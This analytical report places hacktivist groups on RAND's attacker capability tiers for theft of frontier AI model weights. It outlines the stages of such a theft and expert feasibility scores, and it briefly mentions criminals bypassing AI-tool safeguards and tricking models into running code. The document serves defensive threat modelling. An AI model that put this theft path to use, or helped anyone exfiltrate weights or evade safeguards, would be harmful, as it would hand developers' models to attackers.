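# Where hacktivist groups fall on attacker capability scales for frontier model theft

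## Who hacktivists are and what stealing model weights involves

Hacktivism is hacking for a political or social cause. Kaspersky, a security company, says the word was coined in 1996 by Omega, a member of the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow. Hacktivists typically flood a ministry's website with traffic until it stops responding, or replace a company's front page with a slogan, and then announce the attack. Neither act takes anything from the target. Stealing a frontier model, meaning an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time, would be harder, but companies that build these models have reason to ask whether hacktivists could do it.

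Security planners rank attackers by what their operations can do. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, built a five-tier scale of operational capacity, from OC1 up to OC5, the most highly resourced state operations. Where hacktivists fall on it depends on the group and on what the theft would require.

### Three kinds of group under one label

A group becomes hacktivist by declaring a cause. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, defines hacktivism by intent rather than tools, because a state's exploit against enemy infrastructure may look identical to a hacktivist's. The label therefore gives almost no information about a group's skill, and at least three kinds of group use it.

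Most people picture hacktivists as independent collectives of volunteers who share a cause and answer to no sponsor. Anonymous, a decentralised group that operates worldwide, is the familiar example. Its abilities at any time depend on who is taking part.

A state-run persona presents itself in the same way, but a government body operates it. One example is NoName057(16), which floods European websites with traffic in Russia's interest. *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a joint advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in more than a dozen other countries, assesses that a centre established on behalf of the Kremlin created the group as a covert project. The agencies believe that most pro-Russia groups, however, consist of people who support Russia's agenda but have no direct government ties.

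Other groups mix politics with crime. KillSec started as a pro-Russia hacktivist brand and in June 2024 launched a ransomware service, which supplies other criminals with software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), the yearly survey from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes several such conversions and attributes them to a search for funding and visibility. Income affects capability because a group with money can buy access and skills that a volunteer collective has to find among its members.

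Groups also change from one kind to another. Russian military intelligence probably supported the creation of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) in early 2022. By late September 2024, according to CISA and its partners, CARR's administrators had grown unhappy with the agency's support and funding. They founded a new group, Z-Pentest, with an administrator of NoName057(16), and it used CARR's methods without the agency's involvement. ENISA (2026) found that criminal, hacktivist and state operators increasingly rely on similar tools and methods of gaining access, which makes it harder to tell who is behind an attack.

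Public incident counts are a poor guide to who could steal a model, because an afternoon's traffic flood against a town hall's website can count as much as a year-long intrusion into a foreign ministry's network. Hacktivists dominate these counts. ENISA attributed 57.3% of the activity it recorded in the EU in 2025 to ideology, with hacktivist traffic floods prominent in that share, and 5.9% to state espionage.

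### What a copy of the weights is worth

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Producing them is expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Those figures exclude most staff and infrastructure spending.

Running a finished model costs very little by comparison. A thief needs computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. Many more people inside a company know the architecture than can read the weights, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights.

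The developer loses control as well as money. A developer can monitor people who use a model through its service and can cut them off. It can do neither to someone who runs a copy on private hardware, and further training can remove the model's safeguards. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the RAND report's lead author, Nevo partly agreed that stolen weights lose their value for economic competition between countries once a better model appears. But for someone who wants to do serious harm with a model, it hardly matters that the developer has a stronger one a few months later.

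Judging by their record, hacktivists would be more likely to publish stolen weights than to keep them secret, as a spy service has every reason to do. Z-Pentest runs "hack and leak" operations, and Hacktivismo, an offshoot that the Cult of the Dead Cow formed in 1999, argues for the free publication of any information. Publication would give the model to people who could never have stolen it themselves, and nobody could undo the release. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

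A frontier model's weights are harder to copy unnoticed than a folder of emails because they are so large. RAND assumed that they take up terabytes of storage (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes) and expected them to grow substantially.

### The stages of a theft

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, and an attacker will usually have to combine several. RAND counts a vector as successful only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so running code on a company laptop with no useful permissions does not qualify. A hacktivist group could therefore truthfully announce that it had "hacked" an AI developer after doing much less than a theft requires.

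An attacker first needs a foothold on a machine or account inside the developer's network. They may trick an employee out of a password or exploit a flaw in software that the company exposes to the internet. Some flaws are much harder for an attacker to use than others. A known flaw is one that somebody has already reported, even if the vendor hasn't finished a fix or the target hasn't installed it. Attackers and defenders can both read about it. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor and the security community do not yet know about, so called because the vendor has had zero days to deal with it. The attacker has to discover it or get it from someone who did, and the defender has no patch to install. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that attackers can also use zero-days after they get in, to move around a network, defeat the protections around the weights and avoid detection.

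A traffic flood does not reach this first stage, because it works entirely from outside. Groups claimed an intrusion in only 5.1% of the hacktivist incidents that Boutemeur and colleagues recorded against EU member states between July 2024 and June 2025.

The first machine an attacker enters will seldom hold the weights, so the attacker has to move from it to others. This is called lateral movement, and it usually involves collecting more passwords and wider permissions along the way. It takes time, so the attacker also needs persistence, which means keeping access through restarts, password changes and the defenders' attempts at removal. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which began in 2019, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in an IT supplier's software updates. Nevo estimated that the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access. They chose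 more than 200 targets from the 18,000 organisations that installed the update, and a human operator ran each attack manually, so persistence on this scale required paid staff as well as technical skill.

Next, the attacker has to reach the weights. Being on the right network may not be enough, because the developer can encrypt the files or have staff use the model through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. An attacker who cannot defeat these protections may look for a less protected copy elsewhere.

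The last step is exfiltration, copying the data out of the victim's network, and the size of the file makes it slow. Sending two terabytes over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours, compared with under a minute and a half for a gigabyte of stolen documents. The developer can make the transfer take much longer with an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave the environment that holds the weights. The attacker has to avoid detection throughout the transfer, which is the most noticeable part of the operation.

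A recent breach at an AI company followed much of this path. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes an attack on Fireworks, which supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. On October 23, 2026, cybercriminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the firm's research machines. A day later, they used the provider to reach Fireworks development machines, where they ran their own workload. They accessed internal data, invoices, datasets and other AI-related material. Nothing in the account suggests a political motive, but a hacktivist could just as well use the same route through a supplier and then sideways into development systems.

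An insider, meaning an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, can skip most of these steps. Someone who already has permission to read the weights only has to get them out. That makes insiders attractive to groups with more money or persuasive power than technical skill, and some hacktivists have tried to recruit them. Trend Micro's *What is Hacktivism?* describes a group named GlorySec that sought insiders from countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela and offered as much as $200,000 for access to internal government or corporate systems. The offer is not evidence that anyone accepted it.

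### Capability, intent and publicity

The GlorySec case shows why it helps to assess a group's abilities, aims and public claims separately. CISA and its partners found that pro-Russia groups that tamper with industrial equipment intend physical damage but often misunderstand the processes they are trying to disrupt, and cannot predict what their changes will do. These groups mainly seek notoriety, and they "regularly make false or exaggerated claims" about their attacks. Despite their limited skill, they have harmed poorly protected facilities, though a developer's weight storage should be better protected than those were.

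Investigators have caught several groups making false claims, and the National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania's *CTAC 2025 Yearly Report* gives examples. TwoNet claimed to have broken into a water plant's control system, but the system was a decoy. Two smaller groups, Beregini and Perun Svaroga, said they had stolen documents from the Lithuanian Military Academy, but the documents dated from 2022 and came from public archives. Other groups presented screenshots from earlier incidents as proof of their claimed break-ins.

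Even when hacktivists claim only simple traffic floods, the disruption can rarely be confirmed. Boutemeur and colleagues confirmed slowdowns or outages in about 1.5% of the attacks by Keymous+ and Mr Hamza, which were slightly more disruptive than the other leading groups. They found almost no confirmed outages from NoName057(16), the most prolific group. They take this as support for the idea that its campaigns are partly information operations, which would mean the group cares more about announcing attacks than causing outages.

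A group's own claims are therefore weak evidence of skill and should be trusted least. Court records and forensic reports are the most reliable sources, because prosecutors have to defend their allegations before a judge and forensic investigators work from traces on the machines. An indictment is only one side's case until a court rules, but it can correct a group's account of itself. In December 2025, for example, US indictments and sanctions described both CARR and NoName057(16) as state-backed (Uren, 2025). The joint advisory from the same month also ranks among the most reliable sources, as long as the "likely" that the agencies attach to many of their findings is kept.

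Victims' statements come second. Victims know their own networks, but they also have a reputation to protect, and Nevo said that private companies often play down what an intruder did. A statement deserves more weight when outsiders have checked the facts. For example, Fireworks hired Palo Alto Networks' investigation unit to examine its first October breach, and the unit traced the attack to a known, financially motivated criminal group.

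This ordering does not correct for a bias in the public record as a whole. Traffic floods and ransomware become known quickly because the attackers advertise them. Boutemeur and colleagues note that reports of espionage typically appear between six months and more than four years after it happens. A hacktivist group that broke in quietly and kept silent could be missing from every dataset. I expect few such cases among independent collectives, because a theft that nobody hears about does little to promote a cause.

 

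The capability of state-run personas is harder to judge, because even a genuine leak may come from someone else's hack and so doesn't show that the group could have done it. CARR, for example, used its channels to publicise material from hacks that investigators attribute to Russian state hackers.

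## How RAND's scale rates an attacking operation, and where other scales put hacktivists

RAND's five tiers rate an operation by the skill, labour, money and equipment that go into it, whoever carries it out. A scale that ranked groups by reputation would overrate a persona that publishes files stolen by someone else and underrate a skilled group that spends its time on traffic floods.

### The five tiers

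Each tier compares an operation to an imaginary team with a deadline and a budget. "Infrastructure" in the table means the servers, accounts and attack software the team already has at the start.

| Tier and title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
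| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; for an insider, legitimate access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
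| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. Labour also jumps between OC2 and OC3. If "several" means four, an OC2 operation takes about one person-month and an OC3 operation takes forty. A volunteer group can reach OC2 if one competent member gives up a few weeks of free time. To reach OC3, it needs something closer to a paid staff, or unusually skilled volunteers who will keep working for months.

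Having more participants doesn't by itself raise an operation's tier. A popular cause might draw a thousand people into a traffic flood, but most of them contribute only a computer and a connection, while the OC5 definition describes a thousand experts. Each definition describes the most capable operation in its tier, so an operation that falls between two definitions belongs to the higher tier. For example, five professionals who work on a target for two months exceed the OC2 description and fall short of the OC3 one, so their operation counts as OC3.

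RAND warns that a tier's title is only an intuitive example and that the definition overrides it. A hacktivist group can therefore belong in OC3 even if it has no interest in money, and a crime syndicate doesn't belong there automatically. The definitions list hobbyist hackers as typical attackers under OC1, many individual professional hackers under OC2, and world-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees and industrial spies under OC3. Hacktivists aren't listed under any of the five tiers, so placing them requires matching a particular operation to the figures.

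The same people can fall into different tiers depending on how much effort they put into an operation. Experienced hackers who launch completely untargeted "spray and pray" attacks count as OC1. A capable group's untargeted or low-priority attacks count as OC2, and the group reaches OC3 only when it commits professionals to one target for months. States vary too. The top cyber-capable nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. A hacktivist group's long record of quick attacks on weak websites therefore doesn't show what its two best members could do in a few months.

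A single scale also fits some attackers badly. The $200,000 that GlorySec advertised is twenty times the OC2 budget and well within the OC3 budget, but a group with that money and no experienced intruders would match neither description. RAND accepted this limitation when it combined funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure into one measure, and it advises developers to adjust their defences when an attacker differs from the profile.

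### What a feasibility score means

The five tiers describe what goes into an operation. To estimate what an operation at each tier can achieve, RAND rated the feasibility of 38 attack vectors from 1 to 5.

These scores are expert judgements rather than success rates counted from incidents. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six national security officials, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The experts first proposed estimates. RAND then showed them tentative scores, collected their objections and held workshops where they could debate in person. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published figures are a rough average, which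 RAND describes as a conceptual "center of mass". RAND set aside any opinion that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a tier could not use a vector that attackers from that tier had already used.

A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Each score is for one arbitrary operation from the tier against one arbitrary target, so the total risk is higher for a developer that faces many attempts.

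That chance depends on whether the weakness exists at the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to bear the cost and risk if the theft requires it. Willingness may be the biggest difference between hacktivists and the criminals the experts probably had in mind for OC3. A group that wants publicity might accept an easily detected method that a thief would avoid, and it might refuse to blackmail an employee because exposure would discredit its cause.

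The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only the security that is available everywhere, which corresponds to SL1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels. If a vector consisted of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the company had that defence. Attackers at every tier should have lower odds of success than the scores suggest against a frontier developer that protects its weights better than this.

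The reliability of the numbers depends on the kind of attack. Experts largely agreed about digital methods such as exploiting software flaws and stealing credentials. Their answers varied widely on physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, bribery and other approaches with little public research. On AI-specific vectors, such as tricking a model into running code, most agreed that nobody could be confident. Across all vectors, experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the estimates are better supported for the levels that matter for hacktivists.

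### Where ten professionals outdo one

OC2 and OC3 are further apart than any other neighbouring tiers. An OC1 operation scores 3 or more, meaning at least a 40% chance of success, on 3 of the 38 vectors. That count rises to 5 for OC2, 19 for OC3, 29 for OC4 and 36 for OC5.

No vector gains two points between OC1 and OC2. Between OC2 and OC3, eleven do:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
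| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Expanding illegitimate access, such as escalating privileges | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Finding existing flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Deliberately compromising the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Compromising services and equipment the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Compromising outside code that the developer builds in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
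| Bribery and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Physical access to devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Money and time explain much of this. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a zero-day that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser, which is fifty times the OC2 budget and half the OC3 budget. A bribe large enough to tempt a well-paid engineer would also exceed the $10,000 OC2 budget. Compromising a supplier takes time, because the attacker has to break into one company to reach another.

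Scores for other vectors barely change between OC2 and OC3. Attacking software that the target hasn't updated scores 4 at both levels, so nine extra professionals don't raise the score. Social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access, goes from 4 to 5. One competent hacktivist with a few weeks therefore has a good chance of gaining initial access to an ordinary company's systems, but is much less likely to succeed at widening that access and getting past defences that have no published weakness.

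A developer's workload depends heavily on which side of this gap it puts hacktivists. When RAND assigned defences to its security levels, it treated a vector as feasible for a tier if the score was above 1. By that rule OC2 has 15 feasible vectors and OC3 has 29. Moving hacktivists up one tier nearly doubles the list of attacks that the developer has to stop on their account. Nine vectors stay at 1 even for OC3, among them an armed break-in and getting the attacker's own candidate hired. (RAND's text counts eight such vectors, but its score table has nine.)

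The OC3 column needs careful reading because the tier covers both outside gangs and insiders. RAND included insiders because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment. Each OC3 score represents whichever member of the tier is best at that vector. The 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems, for instance, may fit an employee with a badge better than it fits ten hackers in another country. A hacktivist group with OC3 resources but no insider helping it would deserve a lower score on such vectors, but RAND doesn't publish separate figures for the two kinds of attacker.

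The evidence for the eleven gains is also uneven. Seven concern suppliers, physical access, bribery or extortion, where expert opinion varied most, and two concern machine-learning software, where the experts were unsure. The other two, zero-days and expanding illegitimate access, are in digital categories where opinions were close. These two are also the most relevant to a remote group of hackers, so the case for a real gap between OC2 and OC3 doesn't depend on the disputed scores.

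### A three-step theft in numbers

Small differences in the chance of success at each step of a theft compound into a large difference in the chance that the whole theft succeeds. An attacker might trick an employee into giving up a login, use it to gain wider permissions, and then find a less secure copy of the weights on the network. RAND scored each of these steps as a separate vector. Each score is a band with a midpoint of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and multiplying the three midpoints gives a rough chance that all three steps succeed.

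| Step | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 50% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 30% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Finding a less secure copy | 30% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| All three | about 5% | about 11% | about 41% | about 73% |

The chance of completing the chain is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, for an OC2 operation and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 40.5%, for an OC3 operation, which is about four times as high. The bands are wide, but multiplying their lowest values and then their highest values gives ranges that don't overlap, about 5% to 19% for OC2 and about 26% to 60% for OC3.

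Multiplying is correct only if success at one step does not change the odds of the next, and the steps are probably linked. A company whose staff fall for a fake login page may also be careless about permissions and spare copies, and an attacker good enough to manage the first step is likely to be better than average at the second. Multiplying also counts some of the difficulty twice, because RAND asked its experts to consider whether the attacker could carry out any earlier attacks on which a vector depends. Both problems make the products too low. If the steps were as closely linked as possible, the chain would be as likely to succeed as its hardest step, which is 30% for OC2 and 50% for OC3. OC3's advantage would then shrink from roughly fourfold to less than twofold.

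Two other simplifications push the estimate up. The chain ends when the attacker reaches a copy, before any exfiltration, and all the scores assume the average company at SL1. The 11% chance is for an attack on such a company and doesn't estimate a hacktivist's chance against a frontier developer, which would have to be careless to leave a copy of its best model poorly protected. The calculation is more useful for comparing the tiers than for predicting a theft.

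### Where other scales put hacktivists

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) names hacktivists among the attackers the company plans for, which is rare for a frontier developer. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. Its security half aims to protect the model's weights against most attackers, including hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack widely without picking a target.

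Anthropic's list covers the attackers it has to stop, without ranking them by capability. Controls strong enough to stop a crime syndicate will also stop a weaker attacker, so the inclusion of hacktivists alongside organised crime is not evidence that the two are equally capable or that hacktivists belong in OC3.

Anthropic excludes from scope state programmes that target it specifically, as well as about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attack chains around zero-days. Its stated reason is that further testing should confirm that the model would not add meaningfully to the harm these actors can already do, which has little to do with how hard they are to stop. A hacktivist persona could therefore be excluded if a state runs it and gives it full technical support.

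Anthropic also treats insiders differently than RAND does. RAND's OC3 definition includes a senior member of the research team as an example of an insider. Anthropic's ASL-3 covers only "basic" insider risk, from people who have no access to the systems that process weights, and excludes anyone who has standing access or can request it. Defending against the attackers on ASL-3's list is therefore not the same as defending against OC3, even though most of the outside attackers match. The list comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had reached version 3.1 by April 2026.

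*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), comes much closer to a ranking. It includes a table that sorts attackers into three groups to show how much each would gain from AI by 2025. The top group is highly capable states. The middle group is other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised cybercrime. Hacktivists are in the bottom group with less-skilled hackers for hire and opportunistic criminals, a group described as having "novice cyber skills" and limited resources.

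RAND's title for OC3 suggests that the tier corresponds roughly to organised cybercrime. If so, the NCSC places hacktivists at OC2 or below. Novice skills and a limited budget sound more like OC1. The NCSC draws on classified intelligence as well as public material, but its table doesn't include the cases behind the rating. A developer needs to know how capable the best hacktivist group is, and the table gives the whole category one rating, so it doesn't show how much more capable that group is than the typical one.

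A year later, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) grouped hacktivists in nearly the same way, with novice criminals and hackers for hire, as attackers who would improve "from a low base". The agency expected them to get better at opportunistic information gathering and disruption, neither of which is theft from a defended network.

OASIS's *STIX™ Version 2.0. Part 1* (2017) records an attacker's type, skill and resources in separate fields. OASIS is a standards body, and STIX is a common format in which security teams exchange descriptions of attackers. RAND cites it as an earlier attempt to describe some of the qualities that RAND's own tiers combine. Hacktivists come under the type "activist", while skill has seven levels and resources have six. OASIS separates skill from resources because a brilliant attacker may have almost no money, and an attacker of minimal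 skill may have a crime ring's funds.

The skill levels turn on what an attacker can do with software flaws:

| STIX skill level | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| None | Run tools without understanding them |
| Minimal | Use well-known scripts against known weaknesses |
| Intermediate | Use existing toolkits proficiently and plan an attack |
| Advanced | Build new tools for publicly known flaws |
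| Expert | Find and use unknown flaws |
| Innovator | Work in a well-funded team that discovers zero-days and new techniques |
| Strategic | Plant weaknesses in commercial products, as a state can |

Attackers below "expert" all depend on flaws that someone else has already found. RAND's scores for individual zero-days are also among those that rise most between OC2 and OC3, so the line between "advanced" and "expert" is a reasonable but approximate match for the line between those tiers. OASIS doesn't assign activists a skill level, so an analyst has to judge each group separately. This avoids the NCSC's problem of giving one rating to a very mixed category.

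In the OASIS examples for resources, activists appear near the bottom of the six levels. The second level, a "club", is illustrated by unrelated activists who regularly swap tips on a blog. The third, a "contest", is a short-lived effort that dissolves after achieving a single goal, such as the original OpIsrael, a call for volunteers to disrupt Israel's internet for a day. A formally organised group with a leader would be a "team", the fourth level. None of these descriptions includes a budget, but a club or a one-day campaign falls well short of ten professionals working for several months.

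STIX also includes motive, which RAND's tiers consider only through the attacker's willingness to use a vector. OASIS contrasts an ideologically motivated spy, who may work quietly for years, with a vandal who wants notoriety and may soon lose interest. Hacktivists can have either motive or both. The pro-Russia groups that CISA and its partners examined mainly seek notoriety, so by OASIS's reasoning they would struggle to spend months on one target even if they had the skill.

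AI developers' explicit descriptions of attackers are patchy. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions in twelve developers' safety policies. None of the descriptions that Zhang quotes mentions hacktivists. However, the survey covers people who might misuse a model for weapons or cyberattacks, not people who might steal one. Several developers use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them.

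Google DeepMind refers directly to RAND's scale in its policy. It argues that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the OC3 level. This judgement depends on the actors' resources, not their aims, so it would apply equally to a hacktivist group with the same means. Magic, a smaller AI developer, imagines an attacker with the talent of a computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. In RAND's terms, this is one person with an OC3 budget. Zhang would describe such an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would suit hacktivists better than a single tier does, because a collective may have plenty of members and very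 little money. But unlike RAND's tiers, the six attributes don't correspond to sets of defences that a developer could build.

Together, these placements suggest that the ordinary hacktivist group falls below OC3. Only the NCSC's placement amounts to a direct judgement of skill, and the resource examples from OASIS agree with it. Anthropic's list is compatible with any tier up to OC3. None of these placements rules out a higher rating for an exceptional group, or for an ordinary one that puts unusual effort into a single target.

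### Whether the 2024 tiers still hold

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework from weights to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. It reproduced the five tier definitions unchanged, including the dollar figures, and hacktivists still do not appear in them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made a new assessment of what each tier can do. They listed 44 attack vectors and consulted 20 experts through a May 2025 workshop, ten in person and ten in their own time. The experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. Several vectors scored as feasible even for OC1, including exposed credentials, social engineering and the compromise of outside software. In 2024, compromising outside code had scored only 1 for OC1.

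The two sets of scores are not comparable because the experts, the rating method and the thing to steal all differed. An insight, unlike a set of weights, can leak in a short conversation. Still, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the high scores for software suppliers to how easily attackers can exploit the open-source code that most AI development relies on. Systems that handle weights use much of the same code, so the 2024 score for amateurs may now be too low.

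AI is a bigger reason for doubt. The 2024 scores describe what was feasible then, and RAND marked seven vectors whose nature could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five of the AI-specific ones. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, from the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that classifying attackers by their past abilities may no longer be reliable, because AI may let less capable ones operate above their expected level. This is advice, not a measurement, but it applies directly to any attempt to place hacktivists by their record.

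In its 2024 table, the NCSC forecast that AI would give hacktivists and the actors grouped with them a significant gain in social engineering and password theft, a moderate gain in tools, and none in lateral movement. Gains like these would only slightly raise the chance of completing the three-step theft. If AI raised an OC2 operation's social engineering score from 4 to 5 and the other two scores stayed the same, that chance would go from about 11% to about 14%.

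That forecast covered only the two years after January 2024, and it assumed no breakthrough in AI. Models have since become far more capable. Zhang notes that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of cybersecurity concerns. Zhang also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models by six months to a year. A hacktivist can run a downloaded model without its developer monitoring how it is used. The NCSC also expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI tools and sell the result as a service, so hacktivists would not have to adapt a model themselves.

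RAND's definitions accommodate this change better than its scores do. An operation counts as OC3 if it is comparable to the work of ten experienced professionals over several months, even if fewer people carry it out. A lone hacktivist whose AI tools did work of that standard would be running an OC3 operation. With the OC3 scores on all three steps, that person's chance of success against an average company would be about 41%.

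## The tools most hacktivists use: traffic floods, defacement and exposed devices

The best guide to hacktivists' capability tier is the tools they use. Most of their attacks are traffic floods, website defacements, or logins to industrial devices left open to the internet. A flood gives the attacker no access to data. The other two methods get the attacker into a system, but seldom one that would lead to a developer's model weights.

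### How a traffic flood works

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a web server more requests than it can handle, so it slows down or stops responding and real visitors can't get through. In a distributed attack, or DDoS, the requests come from many machines, which makes them harder to block. Some attacks fill the victim's internet connection with traffic. Others use fewer requests, but ones that take the server a lot of work to answer, such as searches of a large database.

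A traffic flood targets systems that are already open to the public. The server responds as it would to any visitor, or not at all. The attacker never logs in, runs no code on the victim's machines and sees no private files, so the flood gives them no further access to the network.

The effects of traffic floods are usually brief. ENISA's *Public administration increasingly targeted by DDoS attacks* reports that floods made up 60% of the incidents affecting EU public bodies and rarely had a significant impact. Data breaches and ransomware were less common but more disruptive.

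### NoName057(16) and its volunteers

NoName057(16) gets much of its flooding power from volunteers. US prosecutors describe the system in *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking*, a December 2025 press release. They allege that staff at the Kremlin-established centre behind the group helped develop a program called DDoSia and created the server network it relies on. Volunteers download the program, which uses their computers to attack websites the group's leaders select. The group posted a daily leaderboard on Telegram and paid the top volunteers in cryptocurrency. Victoria Dubranova, whom prosecutors charged with supporting both NoName057(16) and CARR, pleaded not guilty.

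Police moved against the group in Operation Eastwood between July 14 and 17, 2025. Europol's *Organised crime online* describes it as a joint operation with Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Authorities in 19 countries disrupted more than 100 servers. According to the Europol announcement that Europarabct reposted, police made two arrests, searched 24 homes and warned more than 1,000 supporters, 15 of them administrators, that they could be legally liable.

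Europol described the participants as sympathisers without formal leadership or sophisticated technical skills. The claim about leadership is hard to reconcile with the US account, in which employees of a state-founded centre ran the group's channels and chose its targets. The claim about skills fits the volunteers, who only have to install a program, better than the developers, who built a custom tool and kept a worldwide network running.

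*How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the operation highly disruptive, "at least temporarily". The group quickly rebuilt its capacity and resumed its attacks, according to *Critical Infrastructure Attacks Became Routine for Hacktivists in 2025* (2026), the security company Cyble's summary of its yearly report. A flooding group can recover this way because its servers are interchangeable, but a thief who loses a foothold inside a victim's network has to break in again, against defenders who now know about the attempt.

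### Anonymous Sudan and the ChatGPT outage

Anonymous Sudan, which appeared in January 2023, launched its traffic floods from rented cloud servers. Cloudflare's *Inside LameDuck* (2024), which uses the company's own name for the group, describes a control server that sent commands to these rented servers. They hid the source of the traffic by passing it through open proxies, which are machines belonging to uninvolved third parties that will relay anyone's requests. The group launched more than 35,000 attacks this way in about a year. It often targeted the parts of a website that need the most processing, and often attacked when the site was busiest.

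Cloudflare sells protection against traffic floods, so it has a commercial reason to describe such attackers as advanced. But its description of the network agrees with the US government's allegations as reported by Krebs on Security (2024), a security news site.

OpenAI was one of the targets. Its public log of the incident, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), begins shortly after noon Pacific time on November 8, 2023. OpenAI announced a fix within 40 minutes, but the outages continued. That evening it blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", and it closed the incident about 25 hours after opening it. OpenAI did not name an attacker in the log. Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, and US prosecutors later listed ChatGPT among the group's targets, as CBS News reported.

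Hacktivists disrupted a frontier developer's best-known product for about a day without getting any closer to the model behind it. They flooded the servers that receive questions and return answers, and blocking those servers doesn't let an attacker read the model's files.

In October 2024, the US government announced charges against two Sudanese brothers, aged 22 and 27, who had been in custody since March. Cloudflare had linked the attacks on companies such as OpenAI to the group's threat to hit US firms for as long as Washington interfered in Sudan. The FBI also saw a commercial motive, and said in its complaint that the high-profile attacks were effectively advertisements for a flooding service that the brothers sold for as little as $150 a day or $700 a week. The daily price covered up to 100 attacks, which works out to as little as $1.50 each.

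Europol put the damage to US victims of Anonymous Sudan's attacks at more than $10 million, according to teiss' *US Justice Department indicts two Anonymous Sudan operatives*. One attack, on a Los Angeles hospital in February 2024, forced emergency patients to go elsewhere. But anyone with the $1,000 that RAND allows an OC1 operation could have rented the same network for a week, so damage on this scale is poor evidence of a high capability tier.

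### Defaced websites

To deface a website, an attacker usually gets an administrator's password or exploits a known flaw in the software that runs the site. The attacker then replaces the front page with a slogan or an image. Unlike a traffic flood, this is an intrusion, because the attacker can change files on somebody else's machine.

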